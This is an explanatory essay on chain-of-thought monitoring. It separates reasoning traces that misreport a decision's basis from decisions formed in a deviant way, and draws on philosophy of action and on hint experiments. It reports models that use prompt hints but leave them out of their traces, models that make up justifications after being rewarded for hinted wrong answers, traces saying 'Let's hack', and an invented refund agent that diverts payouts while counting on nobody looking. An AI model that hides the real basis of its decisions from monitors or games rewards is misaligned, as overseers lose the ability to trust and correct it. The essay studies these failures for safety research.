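# What chain-of-thought monitoring requires when reasoning is misreported or a decision is deviantly formed

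## What is a reasoning trace, and in what two ways can it mislead a monitor?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text in which a language model works through a task before it answers or acts. For example, a model deciding whether a customer should get a refund may first write a few lines about the receipt, the date of purchase and the shop's rules, then write "approve" or "refuse". Writing such text helps models with problems that take several steps, and developers now train "reasoning models" to do it at length. Because the text is mostly ordinary language, people can also read it for signs of trouble, which safety researchers call chain-of-thought monitoring. The usefulness of this monitoring depends on how the text relates to the decision that follows.

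A reasoning trace can mislead a monitor in two ways. It can misstate the considerations a decision rested on, or it can state them correctly even though the decision was formed in a way that had nothing to do with their merits. Philosophers of action have known about the human counterpart of the second failure since at least the 1960s.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, and picks one. The trace and the answer come out of this same process. *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark for causal judgment in language models, sets it out formally. Let *x* be the prompt. The output is a single sequence *z* = [*s*; *y*], where *s* is the trace and *y* the answer, and its probability is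 a product over tokens:

p(*z* | *x*) = ∏ₜ p(*z*ₜ | *x*, *z*₍<ₜ₎)

where *z*₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens already written. The answer comes after the trace, so it can depend on the trace. But it can also depend on *x* directly. The prompt is still there when the model writes its answer, and nothing in the formula obliges the model to go by way of *s*.

A model can nevertheless depend on its trace to reason. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information moves up through a stack of layers as the model processes each token, and it cannot move back down. To feed a late result into an early layer, the model has to write a token and read it in again. The trace is therefore a kind of working memory, and any long enough series of dependent steps must pass through it somewhere. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) bases much of its case for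 monitoring on the model's need for the trace on hard enough tasks, and on people's ability, by default, to understand what the model writes there. The paper adds that this guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, which may leave out the incriminating part.

On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to. The necessity of a trace is the degree to which the model needs the written reasoning, whether to reach its answer or to process a particular factor. Necessity is probably low for an easy task such as a refund claim with a clear receipt.

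Developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final answer and put little direct pressure on the trace. As Korbak and colleagues point out, the trace may therefore contain things that training would penalize in the model's outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. This helps anyone reading the trace, but rewarding correct answers does not reward the model for accurately describing how it reached them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal by Levy and colleagues to think of the trace as an "externalized computational state" rather than as communication. On that view, the trace is more like rough working than a message, though the overseer still reads it as a message.

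### What a monitor does with it

A monitor is a person or model that reads a trace, usually together with the action, and judges whether some property of concern is present. It is often a second language model. When it flags something, the operator can block the response, substitute a safer action or investigate further.

Researchers define monitorability as how accurately a given monitor can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour from the material it is given. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), for example, uses six evaluations in which the monitor gets the trace and some context about the task, but not the final answer. Several of them plant an influence in the prompt, such as a hint at the answer to a science question or a remembered fact about the user that could sway a recommendation. The experimenters run each question with and without the influence to establish its effect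 on the model's behaviour, then check whether the monitor can find that influence in the reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) justifies testing monitors directly on the practical grounds that even a readable and faithful trace is useful only if a monitor can use it to detect dangerous behaviour.

A monitor who reads "the receipt is valid, so I approve" will naturally conclude that the model approved because of the receipt, and that it would have refused if the receipt had not been a good enough reason to pay. Either conclusion can be false while the other is true.

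### Why causing is not enough

Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) gave the causal theory of action its modern form. The theory holds that a reason explains an act only if it caused the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates the argument with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut, and he also wants a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. Either desire would justify the trip, but suppose Larry went for the haircut. On Davidson's view, the haircut is his reason because his desire for it caused him to go and his desire for soda did not. If Larry tells a friend that he went for the soda, he cites a reason he had, but not the one he acted on.

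So an explanation has to pick out the cause. But Davidson also saw that this is not enough, and in "Freedom to Act" (1973) he gave the standard counterexample. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. The same want and belief that caused the loosening would also have given him a reason to let go, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

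Brewer (1995), in *Mental Causation*, identifies what is missing in the climber's case. The climber's attitudes are a reason for letting go, but that fact plays no part in making him let go. The attitudes affect him as any bad fright would. Another of Brewer's cases involves no trembling hands and is closer to what a language model does. A woman knows that there are five boys in a room. A hypnotist has arranged that whatever she comes to believe next will make her believe that the room contains twelve children. She sees seven girls and comes to believe that there are twelve children. Her conclusion is true, and her evidence for it is good and did cause it, but she would have reached the same conclusion if she had seen three girls or a dog.

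Davidson required that the attitudes cause the act "in the right way". He came to doubt that anyone could explain this phrase without circularity, and Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, argues that this doubt is justified. A rougher test is enough for sorting cases. If considerations produce a decision because they support it, the decision should change when that support changes. The woman under hypnosis and the climber both fail this test. The climber's fingers would have slipped even if letting go could no longer have freed him of the weight.

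### Two questions to ask of a trace

Here, a language model's decision is the point at which it settles on an answer or action. This definition is functional and assumes nothing about consciousness. The basis of the decision is the set of considerations that actually produced it. We can then ask two questions about any trace.

A reasoning trace is a faithful report if it names the real basis for the decision, and a misreport if it leaves out part of the basis that mattered or names considerations that played no part. Anthropic gives the analogy of a student who finds a note with the answer before an exam, uses it, and then writes out a solution that never mentions the note. Two reasoning models from early 2025 did the equivalent more often than not.

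A decision's formation is sound if the considerations it was based on produced it because they support it, and deviant if they caused it in a way that does not depend on whether they support it.

In an invented example, a shop uses an agent to decide refund claims, and the shop's rule is to pay when the receipt is valid. A customer of nine years submits a valid receipt, and the agent approves her claim.

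| | Sound formation | Deviant formation |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful report** | (a) The agent approves because the receipt is valid, and its trace cites the receipt. | (c) The thought of the receipt triggers a stock phrase, "claim approved", which the final step copies. The trace cites the receipt. |
| **Misreport** | (b) The agent approves because the receipt is valid, but its trace cites the customer's loyalty. | (d) The thought of the receipt triggers the stock phrase, and the trace cites the customer's loyalty. |

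All four cases end in the same correct approval, so nobody could tell them apart by checking this action alone. The cases differ in what a reader of the trace would expect to happen next time.

In (a) she would expect the right things. In (b) she would wrongly think that a new customer with an equally good receipt might be turned away, and that an old customer with no receipt might be paid. The shop has no complaint about the decision, which followed its rule; only the account of it is false. The formula above allows this, because the agent can read the receipt straight from the prompt while it writes about something else. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) contrasts a path from prompt to trace to answer with a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the trace.

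Case (c) is like the climber's. Suppose that any mention of receipts tends to trigger the words "claim approved" in this agent, perhaps because the two often appeared together in its training data. The trace reads "The receipt is valid. Claim approved." The receipt's validity did start the process that led to approval, and it appears in the trace. Now suppose the shop stops giving refunds on sale goods, and the next claim is for a coat from the sale. The receipt is still valid, but it no longer supports approval. The agent in (a) refuses the claim, while the agent in (c) writes about the receipt, produces its phrase and pays. A reader who had correctly learned from earlier traces that this agent decides on receipts would not have predicted this.

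In (d) the reader is wrong about the basis, and correcting that mistake would not be enough. Even after learning that the receipt was the basis all along, she would still expect the agent to refuse the coat.

Case (c) is not a misreport, because a cause that works through an intermediate step is still a cause. The thought about the receipt moved the agent by way of the word "receipt" rather than the fact that the receipt was valid, just as the climber's wish made him let go by way of his nerves.

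A stricter notion of faithfulness would also count (c) as a misreport. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and also "correctly describes how they relate to one another" in guiding the decision. A trace that presents the receipt as grounds for approval, when it was only a trigger, fails the second condition. This is a reasonable ideal for explanations, but it groups together two different problems. A more candid report would fix (b), whereas in (c) it would only reveal that the agent decides badly. It is therefore better to require that a faithful report name the basis for the decision, but not that it describe the mechanism by which that basis worked.

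Both questions are also separate from whether the model used its trace. The agent in (c) relied on its trace too directly, by copying the approval from it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, where a model keeps writing long after it has committed to its answer. Such a trace doesn't affect the decision, but it may still give the right basis for it. For example, an agent might settle a claim as soon as it sees a valid receipt, then write three paragraphs that correctly give the receipt as the reason.

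A decision that a language model reaches through a trace is not deviant merely because each step follows the probabilities given the text so far. *CausalFlip* comes close to saying that it is when it calls chain-of-thought reasoning "essentially correlational" on that ground. But a model's probabilities may favour "approved" after "the receipt is valid" and switch to "refused" once the text adds that the coat was in the sale. Such a model is tracking support in the sense that matters here. Another model may have learned only that receipts and approvals go together. Both pick their tokens in the same way, so they must differ in how they respond when the case changes.

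### Bad aims, truly reported

Most people who recommend reading traces have a different case in mind, in which the trace openly shows the problem. Korbak and colleagues note that models which exploit flaws in their reward functions, manipulate data or follow planted instructions often write lines in the trace such as "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

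Suppose the refund agent has an aim of this sort: it has come to want money to reach a certain bank account. It writes, "This claim pays the account I want to pay, and the receipt is valid, so nobody will look twice. Approve." The agent states the basis for its decision in the trace. The decision also depends on that basis in the right way, because the agent would not have wanted to approve a claim that paid into another account. On both questions, this case belongs in (a), with the honest clerk.

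"Sound" here describes how a decision relates to the considerations behind it, not whether those considerations are good, so the thieving agent's decision can be sound. Davidson made the same allowance for people. When we learn that a man started a war because he meant to end all wars by it, we learn his reason, even if his belief was false and the result terrible. The thieving agent acts on a bad reason and reports it, so a monitor can see the bad aim in the trace. In (b), the same agent writes only that the receipt is valid, and the monitor sees what looks like an ordinary refund.

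## When is a decision formed in a deviant way rather than from bad reasons?

The thieving agent reasons well from a bad aim. The agent with the stock phrase has no bad aim, and the valid receipt it thinks of is a good reason to pay. A shopkeeper would complain about both agents, but only the stock phrase makes a decision deviant. Philosophers have tried to explain exactly why since Davidson published the climber's case in 1973, and they still disagree.

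### From the hand to the decision

In the climber's case, things go wrong between the desire and the movement of the hand. In another standard case, which Keil sets beside it, they go wrong later, when a gunman misses his victim but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The refund agent goes wrong earlier than either of them, between considering the receipt and settling on "approve". Nothing goes wrong between that decision and the shop's paying.

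Authors use the term "antecedential" deviance in different ways, though it seems to fit decisions formed in a deviant way. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, defines it as an improper connection between mental events and bodily movements. In his example, Robyn intends to wave her cat off the windowsill, remembers the cat's temper, and shakes so badly that her shaking hand gets the cat off the windowsill. Yet he also applies the term to a woman whose desires a hypnotist planted before she had formed any intention. Because the term covers both cases, it doesn't identify where the fault occurs, so it is safer to name the step from reasons to decision explicitly.

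Epistemologists have long studied a related step, from reasons to belief. They call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* takes its main example of deviance from Alvin Plantinga. A man suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This rattles him, so he drops his tea, which scalds his leg, and he comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief, but it is not his evidence for it.

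Plantinga's case concerns a belief, and Sylvia's presence is no evidence of a sore leg. The case can be adapted to a decision by adding that the man has promised to leave any party at which Sylvia appears. When he sees her, he spills his tea, scalds his leg, and decides to go home and bandage it. Seeing her gives him a good reason to leave and causes his decision to leave, but he leaves because of the burn. His decision is deviant in relation to Sylvia and sound in relation to the burn, so it makes little sense to ask whether a decision was properly formed without saying which consideration is meant. In a second version, there is no tea. He sees Sylvia and gets so flustered that he finds himself resolved to go, without thinking of his promise, and he would have been just as resolved if the promise had lapsed. Here he does not decide for any other reason either, so he is in the same position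 as the agent with the stock phrase.

Applying a case about belief to decisions assumes that the two work alike, which Kieran Setiya denies. According to Blake-Turner, in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, Setiya thinks that acting for a reason requires causation, but that believing something for a reason requires only the belief itself and a further belief that the reason is evidence for it. Blake-Turner would extend the causal requirement to belief. The dispute matters little here, since even Setiya accepts a causal requirement for action, and decisions to pay or refuse fall under action.

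### What counts as a decision in a machine

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, takes a human decision to be a mental action in which someone makes an effort to resolve a practical uncertainty and so forms an intention. Nobody can show that a language model makes an effort, but the functional reading doesn't require one. On that reading, a model has settled on an answer once cutting off the rest of its trace at any point would not change the answer it gives.

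Claims about an agent's aims can be justified in a similar way. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) revives Harry Frankfurt's view that behaviour is purposive when something would correct its course if it were interfered with. Frankfurt allowed that a mechanism could make these corrections without the corrections being the agent's own action. So one can say that the thieving agent aims at a certain bank account, because if the account were moved to a different claim, the agent would approve that claim instead. This describes how its choices would change, and leaves open whether the agent has a mind or is responsible for anything.

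A decision can be deviantly formed without any malfunction. David Armstrong compared the deviant cases to a computer whose internal processes have become disorganized, so that one state no longer brings about another by standard computing practices. Keil replies that nothing in the climber's deliberation has malfunctioned. The refund agent also picks its tokens just as a sound agent does, so an engineer looking for a breakdown would find none.

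### Attempts to define "the right way"

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kevin McCain holds that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason is a direct cause, one that would change the belief if we intervened on it and set aside everything else causally relevant. This excludes the Sylvia case, where the cause works through the tea and the pain, but it also excludes much ordinary reasoning. Suppose Sally infers *q* from *p*, and then *t* from *q*. On McCain's account, her belief in *t* depends on *p* but is not based on it. A reasoning trace is a long series of such steps, and it would be odd if the receipt in its first line could not be the basis of an approval ten lines later.

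Directness also lets in cases that it should keep out. Jewell (2015), in *Believing for Reasons*, imagines Margo, who has a brain lesion with one freakish effect: her belief that her coffee is bitter directly causes a belief that Vincent Gallo loves shellfish. The chain could hardly be shorter, and the coffee is still not her reason. (McCain, as Jewell reads him, is prepared to say that it is.)

John Turri appeals to habits instead. On his account, a person bases a belief on a reason if the reason's causing the belief manifests a cognitive trait, which is a disposition to form beliefs in certain circumstances, such as believing what one sees or drawing a valid inference. Single links in the chain between Sylvia and the sore leg may manifest such a trait, but the chain as a whole does not. The account depends on the difference between manifesting a disposition and merely behaving in line with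 it. Blake-Turner illustrates this difference with Sosa's example of a fragile vase that a demon blasts with a ray at the moment it hits the floor. The demon does this because it hates fragile things hitting hard surfaces, so the vase shatters because it is fragile. But the shattering does not manifest the vase's fragility, because the demon causes it.

A decision can be deviantly formed even when it comes from a habit rather than an accident. Another of Jewell's characters, Ann, has a compulsion to believe that people are her friends whenever she believes something bad about them. She denounces the compulsion but cannot stop it. One day she concludes that her boss is rude, and at once believes that her boss is her friend. A stable disposition produces this belief, but her boss's rudeness is not her reason for it. The refund agent is in Ann's position, since its stock phrase is a habit.

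The answer therefore depends on which disposition one has in mind. Blake-Turner suggests a disposition to treat the consideration as a reason. Someone who has it will cite the consideration when asked and, other things being equal, will hold off when evidence undercuts its support. For a language model, readiness to cite the consideration is weak evidence of this disposition, because the truth of such citations is in doubt. Readiness to hold off is much better evidence, and the agent lacked it when it paid for the coat from the sale. Blake-Turner also raises the unresolved worry that telling a manifested disposition from a merely matching one may already require knowing which chains are deviant.

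In Jewell's reconstruction of Wedgwood's *The normative force of reasoning* (2006), the earlier thoughts must cause the conclusion precisely because they make it rational. This amounts to having a general disposition to draw a conclusion when given thoughts that make it rational. Wedgwood accepts that normative facts, meaning facts about what supports what, therefore have effects in the world, and argues that a naturalist can accept this too. Of all the proposals, this one best explains the refund cases. On this account, the sound agent refuses the coat because the receipt no longer supports a refund.

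Jewell objects with the example of Carlos, who loses the disposition to infer "*q*" from "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*" because of a disease, then regains it through a lucky lesion. Carlos now draws all the right conclusions, but he does so through a malfunction, and Jewell thinks he does not draw them for reasons. Wedgwood had anticipated a similar objection and replied that a narrow, implanted compulsion is not reasoning, because reasoning requires a fairly general ability. Jewell thinks that dispositions, however general, cannot capture reasoning, and appeals instead to a capacity whose function is sensitivity to reasons.

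The Carlos case is hard to apply to a language model. The intuition depends on a contrast between a healthy brain and a damaged one, but training produced all of a model's dispositions, and nobody can say which of them count as damage. Wedgwood's remark about generality is easier to apply. An agent that responds to support only when the subject is receipts may just have learned a more elaborate stock phrase.

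Brewer sets a stricter standard, requiring that a person also grasp why her belief is right. In his example, a hypnotist makes a woman believe there are twelve children, whatever she has just seen. Suppose the hypnotist now stays for good and always installs the correct sum, so that when she knows of five boys and sees three girls, she comes to believe there are eight children. Her beliefs follow her evidence, but Brewer still calls them blind hunches because she lacks that grasp. She would pass the rough test of changing the support and checking whether the conclusion changes too. Sound formation, as used here, therefore requires less than understanding. That is enough for a monitor as long as whatever plays the hypnotist's role stays reliable.

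A person can believe that a reason supports a conclusion without using that belief in reasoning. Ru Ye proposes that a person bases a belief on a reason when the reason causes the belief because the person takes it to support the belief. Against a close relative of this view, Jewell describes John, who believes that Anna is rude and that her rudeness makes her likely to be his friend. A lesion turns these two beliefs into the belief that she is his friend, and John makes no use of the connecting belief in reasoning. Similarly, when a model writes "the receipt is valid, and that supports approval," the statement about support may only help trigger the approval, without the model reasoning from it.

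Other philosophers start from the climber's loss of control. Schlosser, in *Bending it Like Beckham*, requires that an attitude cause the movement in virtue of its content, and the climber's nerves break that connection. Torbjörn Tännsjö objected that when he kicks a ball, many of his leg movements correspond to nothing in the content of his wish. Schlosser replies that the intention causes the kick as a whole, while the motor system controls its parts at a lower level of explanation. This may well answer the objection about kicks, but Schlosser's requirement is too weak for decisions, because Ann's compulsion does respond to the content of her belief about her boss, though in a way unrelated to what that content supports.

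Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, measures a person's control over a result by their success rate across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances. A darts player who hits the bullseye in 11 of 100 varied throws has control of 0.11 over hitting it. On this account, behaviour is non-deviant if its success is within the person's normal range and came about by the pathways that normally produce such successes. When Frankie shuts his eyes, swings wildly and hits a home run, his success meets neither condition.

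For refunds, whether an approval is deviant under Shepherd's definition depends on which circumstances are chosen. Across a thousand ordinary claims with valid receipts, the stock phrase succeeds every time and is the normal pathway to success, so those approvals would count as non-deviant. If a few hundred claims for sale goods are added, the same pathway starts to fail. Shepherd knows that the set must be chosen with care and asks that it give an "interesting" measure of control. But a set is interesting for a refund clerk when it includes claims where a valid receipt doesn't justify a refund, so choosing the set relies again on the idea of rational support.

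Di Nucci would drop the search for the right kind of cause. In Frankfurt's example, a driver lets his car coast downhill without touching the wheel because he is content with its speed and direction. He is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to step in. An approval might be under guidance in the same sense if the agent would have withdrawn it once the receipt stopped counting. This account suits a tester because it depends on what would have happened. But it doesn't identify which of several reasons the driver had for going down the hill, which was Davidson's original question.

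### Why no definition may be coming

Keil thinks Davidson was right to give up on fully specifying the right kind of causal chain. A list of conditions that excluded every wrong chain would amount to a strict law that an intentional action of a certain kind occurs whenever those conditions hold. Davidson held that no strict laws connect minds with bodies, because too many things can interfere for any list of them to be complete.

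Keil adds his own argument that nature does not sort causal chains into right and wrong ones, just as chemistry does not sort a drug's effects into main effects and side effects, which differ only in that nobody wanted the side effects. The agent's plans do not sort the chains in advance either, because plans leave details unspecified, just as Flaubert never tells us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder. The gunman had not thought about pigs, so the pigs contradict nothing in his plan. He can say only afterwards that he did not mean it to happen like that. To test such verdicts, Keil borrows a question from Christoph Lumer: if the agent had known of the complication beforehand, would he have gone ahead in the same way? A footballer whose shot grazes the goalkeeper on its way into the net would still have taken the same shot.

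This is a good argument against a definition, but it has less force against testing. Keil objects to counterfactual cures because they need an assessor who knows more than the agent did when he acted. A tester of language models is such an assessor, and she can run the case again with one thing changed. She can find out whether this approval would have survived the sale without listing every wrong route. But her tests still have Keil's blanks, as does the shop's rule. She will try only the changes that occur to her, so a decision that passes may still depend on the wrong thing in a way she never thought to test.

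### The superstitious lawyer

All these proposals except guidance assume that a reason must cause whatever is based on it. Keith Lehrer's 1971 case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, was meant to show that it need not. A lawyer defends a man accused of eight murders. The evidence for the first seven is overwhelming, and everyone wants to believe that the same man committed the eighth. The lawyer reads in his cards, in which he has absolute faith, that his client is innocent of the eighth. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that really does clear the man of that murder. He sees that it does, but the case is so horrific that the reasoning alone could never have convinced him, and only his faith in the cards sustains his belief.

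Lehrer thought that the reasoning still gives the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed because he thought the lawyer does not know if the cards alone fix the belief. Marshall Swain tried to satisfy both intuitions by counting a reason as a basis if it would have caused the belief had the actual cause been absent and the lawyer still held the belief. More recently, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter argue that the lawyer genuinely infers innocence from the evidence and that inferring is enough for basing, though they do not claim that he has knowledge.

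Bondy and Carter may be right about what the lawyer deserves credit for, but someone who has to predict him needs a different notion of a decision's basis, namely what in fact produced it. In his case that is the cards. He would go on believing in his client if a flaw turned up in his reasoning, but he would stop if a new reading of the cards went against the client. A memo that cited only the evidence would therefore misreport the basis of his decision, however good the evidence was.

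### Thoughts that someone else planted

John Bishop called causal chains that run through a second agent's intentional actions "heteromesial". Buckareff takes the best-known example from Christopher Peacocke. A neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and decides to produce in him exactly the motor impulses that would carry them out. The man's arm moves as he intended, but whether it moves is up to the neurophysiologist, even if the neurophysiologist has a policy of always obliging. Philosophers widely agree that the man does not act in such a case, but they dispute whether every chain through a second agent rules out action.

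Buckareff wants to extend the verdict to reasons. In one of Derk Pereboom's cases, neuroscientists press a button just before Professor Plum begins to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and he decides to murder Ms. White as a result. Pereboom designed the case to show only that Plum is not free, so Plum still acts intentionally and responds to reasons. Buckareff answers that the manipulation is deviance of Peacocke's kind, so Plum does not exercise intentional agency at all. Pereboom also holds that Plum would be just as excused if a machine that arose by chance, with no designer, had manipulated him, in which case the second agent makes no difference.

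Barry describes a milder case of the same problem, in which a hypnotist, Evan, makes Marti want to impress him and believe that hockey tickets will do it. She buys the tickets. Barry is sure that she does not act intentionally.

The test of support gives a less sweeping answer. If Marti learned that Evan hates hockey, she would presumably keep her money, so her decision follows properly from her reasons, and the problem is how she acquired them. Brewer's woman with the twelve children is different, because the hypnotist fixed her conclusion and her evidence could not change it. A line that somebody else writes into a model's trace can work either way. The model may weigh it, as Marti weighs her planted belief, or the line may fix the answer whatever the rest of the trace supports. Only the second case is deviant formation in the sense used here. The test of support does not address whether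 a properly formed decision based on planted reasons is still the model's own, which is the question that divides Buckareff and Pereboom.

### Bad aims, false premises and invalid inferences

Decisions usually go wrong in more ordinary ways. The refund agent may mistake a forged receipt for a valid one, infer that a customer who has complained twice this month must be lying, or, like the thief, want the wrong thing. None of these decisions is deviant, because the considerations still move the agent as reasons. It will refuse the forged claim once it learns of the forgery, and it will stop treating the customer as a liar once it sees that honest people often complain twice.

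A bad reason can still be the reason for which someone acts. In Blake-Turner's example, a man brings an umbrella because he thinks it goes with his outfit. He is wrong, but his reason for bringing it is still that it goes with his outfit. Bondy and Carter similarly distinguish a woman who expects rain because of her horoscope, which is a bad basis, from one who simply wakes up feeling sure of it and has no basis.

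These cases show that "support" has to be judged by the system's own standard, meaning what it treats, across many cases, as counting in favour of what. If only genuine support counted, every invalid inference would be deviant, and Wedgwood's account does cover only rational reasoning. But we still need to explain why the stock phrase is not also a standard, since this agent may simply hold that any receipt is enough.

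To tell whether an agent follows a bad rule or has a deviant habit, we have to look at the rest of its conduct. An agent with that crude rule would treat the sale as irrelevant wherever it came up. The agent with the stock phrase may correctly tell a customer that sale goods are not refundable, and then refund the coat. Like Ann, it breaks a standard that it otherwise keeps. Some systems may show no such standard anywhere else, and for them there is perhaps no fact of the matter about which it is.

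### Is deviance only a gap in the report?

A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that there are two failures. On this view, the agent's trace is merely incomplete, because it mentions the receipt but omits the odd way the receipt led to approval. If the trace also included "The word 'receipt' tends to bring up the phrase 'claim approved', and the phrase will settle this claim", nothing would be missing. The sceptic concludes that the supposed deviance is a misreport that a longer trace could correct.

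The longer trace is better, because a monitor who read it would stop trusting the agent with sale goods. But the agent would still pay for the coat. Even if the climber described his nerves accurately at the inquest, he would not have slipped on purpose. Ann knows about her compulsion, but knowing has not helped her form any belief for a better reason. On the stricter notion of faithfulness, an explanation must also describe how the causes worked, so the agent's usual trace would be a misreport. The agent would then have two faults, and the longer trace would correct the misreport but not the way the decision was formed.

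Unlike the climber, who testifies after the event, a language model writes its trace before it answers. If the trace includes a candid sentence about the stock phrase, the model reads that sentence when it settles the claim, and might then check the shop's rule and refuse. This would improve the decision by giving the model something new to reason from, but a model with a strong enough habit could write the same sentence and still pay.

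## How often do reasoning traces misreport the basis of a decision?

A misreport can be an omission, which leaves out a consideration that mattered, or an addition, which names one that played no part. The refund agent does both when it pays because of a customer's receipt but cites her loyalty. Researchers have mostly measured omission, which is easier.

An experimenter can detect an omission by adding a consideration to the prompt, checking that it changes the answer, and looking for it in the trace. To detect an addition, she has to show that a consideration in the trace did not contribute to the answer. She can remove it and see whether the answer stays the same, but it may stay the same only because another reason then produces it. Larry, for example, went to the barber's because he wanted a haircut, but he would still have gone for the soda if he hadn't wanted one.

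### The hint experiment

In the usual experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question, say with D, and the experimenter asks it again with a hint in the prompt that points to C. The hint may be a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, or fake metadata containing an answer key. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change. The experimenter keeps only these cases and counts how often the model acknowledges using the hint in its reasoning trace. If the model switches to the hinted answer 200 times and acknowledges using the hint in 50 of those traces, the acknowledgment rate is 25%.

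In 2025, Anthropic adapted a 2023 design by Turpin and colleagues to test how often models that used a hint in the prompt mentioned it in their reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. For a group of more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Non-reasoning models probably do worse, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often.

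Anthropic also tried to raise the rate by training Claude on hard maths and coding problems, where it would have more use for its trace. The rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of their traces. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead, for example that eating fish increases the risk of cancer. Such a trace seems to add a false account of the decision as well as omit the hint, because the model would probably not have relied on that argument without the hint. Anthropic's percentages measure only how often the traces mention the hint, not how often they add a false account.

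### Newer models and a dispute over counting

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five kinds of hint that add text to the prompt switched the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the hint was acknowledged in 69.7% of these traces, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The acknowledgment rate was almost unrelated to model size but varied with the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for stolen answers, 53.9% for the professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

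These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they do not show that models have become more candid. Young also tested R1 and found a rate of 74.8%, compared with Anthropic's 39%. He suggests that his hints were blunter, that his judge applied a broader standard, and that the version of R1 he used may have been updated. His stolen-answer hint, for instance, explicitly instructed the model to use the information.

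Some of the switches may also be due to chance, because each model answered each unhinted question only once. When Young moved the target option to first place without adding any text, the models switched to it 186 times. With the hint about a previous answer, they switched 650 times. If chance accounts for close to 186 of those, the figure of 35.5% is too low, because chance switches were counted as failures to report the hint's influence.

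The choice of judge matters even more. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A set of 38 search patterns found acknowledgments in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to check the rest raised this to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 on its own gave the 69.7% above. For the professor's opinion, the patterns and panel together gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. These two methods disagreed on 885 of the professor traces, and Claude was stricter on all but two of those. The ranking of the 12 models also changed, and Qwen3.5-27B came first by one method and seventh by the other.

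The two methods give different results because a trace can mention the professor and then argue for C on other grounds. The search patterns count the mention, whereas Claude had to judge whether the trace treated the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A faithful report names the basis of the decision, so Claude's question is the right one for measuring misreports. A mention may be enough for a monitor who only needs to know when to look closer. Comparing rates from studies that use different judges tells us little.

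Reasoning traces mention the hint more often than the answers that follow them. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. The words appeared in the trace but not in the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. The second figure may be too low because the search words included "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can appear in any discussion of a science question.

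### Does leaving out a hint make a report false?

A common objection to all these studies is that nobody's explanation of a decision lists everything that influenced it. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that we accept this from people, who cannot name every factor in a decision and would need far too many words if they could. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiment confuses incomplete reports with unfaithful ones, because a model's computation is spread across its network and any written account of it must leave things out. On multi-step questions, they found that many of the traces flagged by the hint test counted as faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models. METR (2025), in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, accepts that nobody should take a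 trace at face value, but asks whether it holds enough information for developers to monitor a model.

The objection is right about explanations in general, but a hint that switches the answer from D to C is a large influence, the one a reader would most want to know about, and mentioning it takes only a few words. A shortage of space doesn't explain Anthropic's result either, because the traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than the ones that mentioned it.

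The objection is stronger against the further claim that everything else in such a trace is made up. Another post, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, suggests that hidden information can nudge a model's choices at many points along the trace while leaving each step plausible. If so, the trace omits the hidden information, but the considerations it does include helped produce the answer.

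A second objection is that models can follow these hints without written reasoning. A model can copy a professor's answer of C without working anything out, so there may be nothing to write down. Anthropic concedes that its questions were not hard enough to require a trace, and that a model might have to mention its real reasoning on harder ones. This would explain the omissions, but the reports would be no more accurate. The objection also predicts that omissions will become rarer when a model has to work out what the influence implies, and a study from August 2026 tested this.

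### Influences that nobody asks the model to hide

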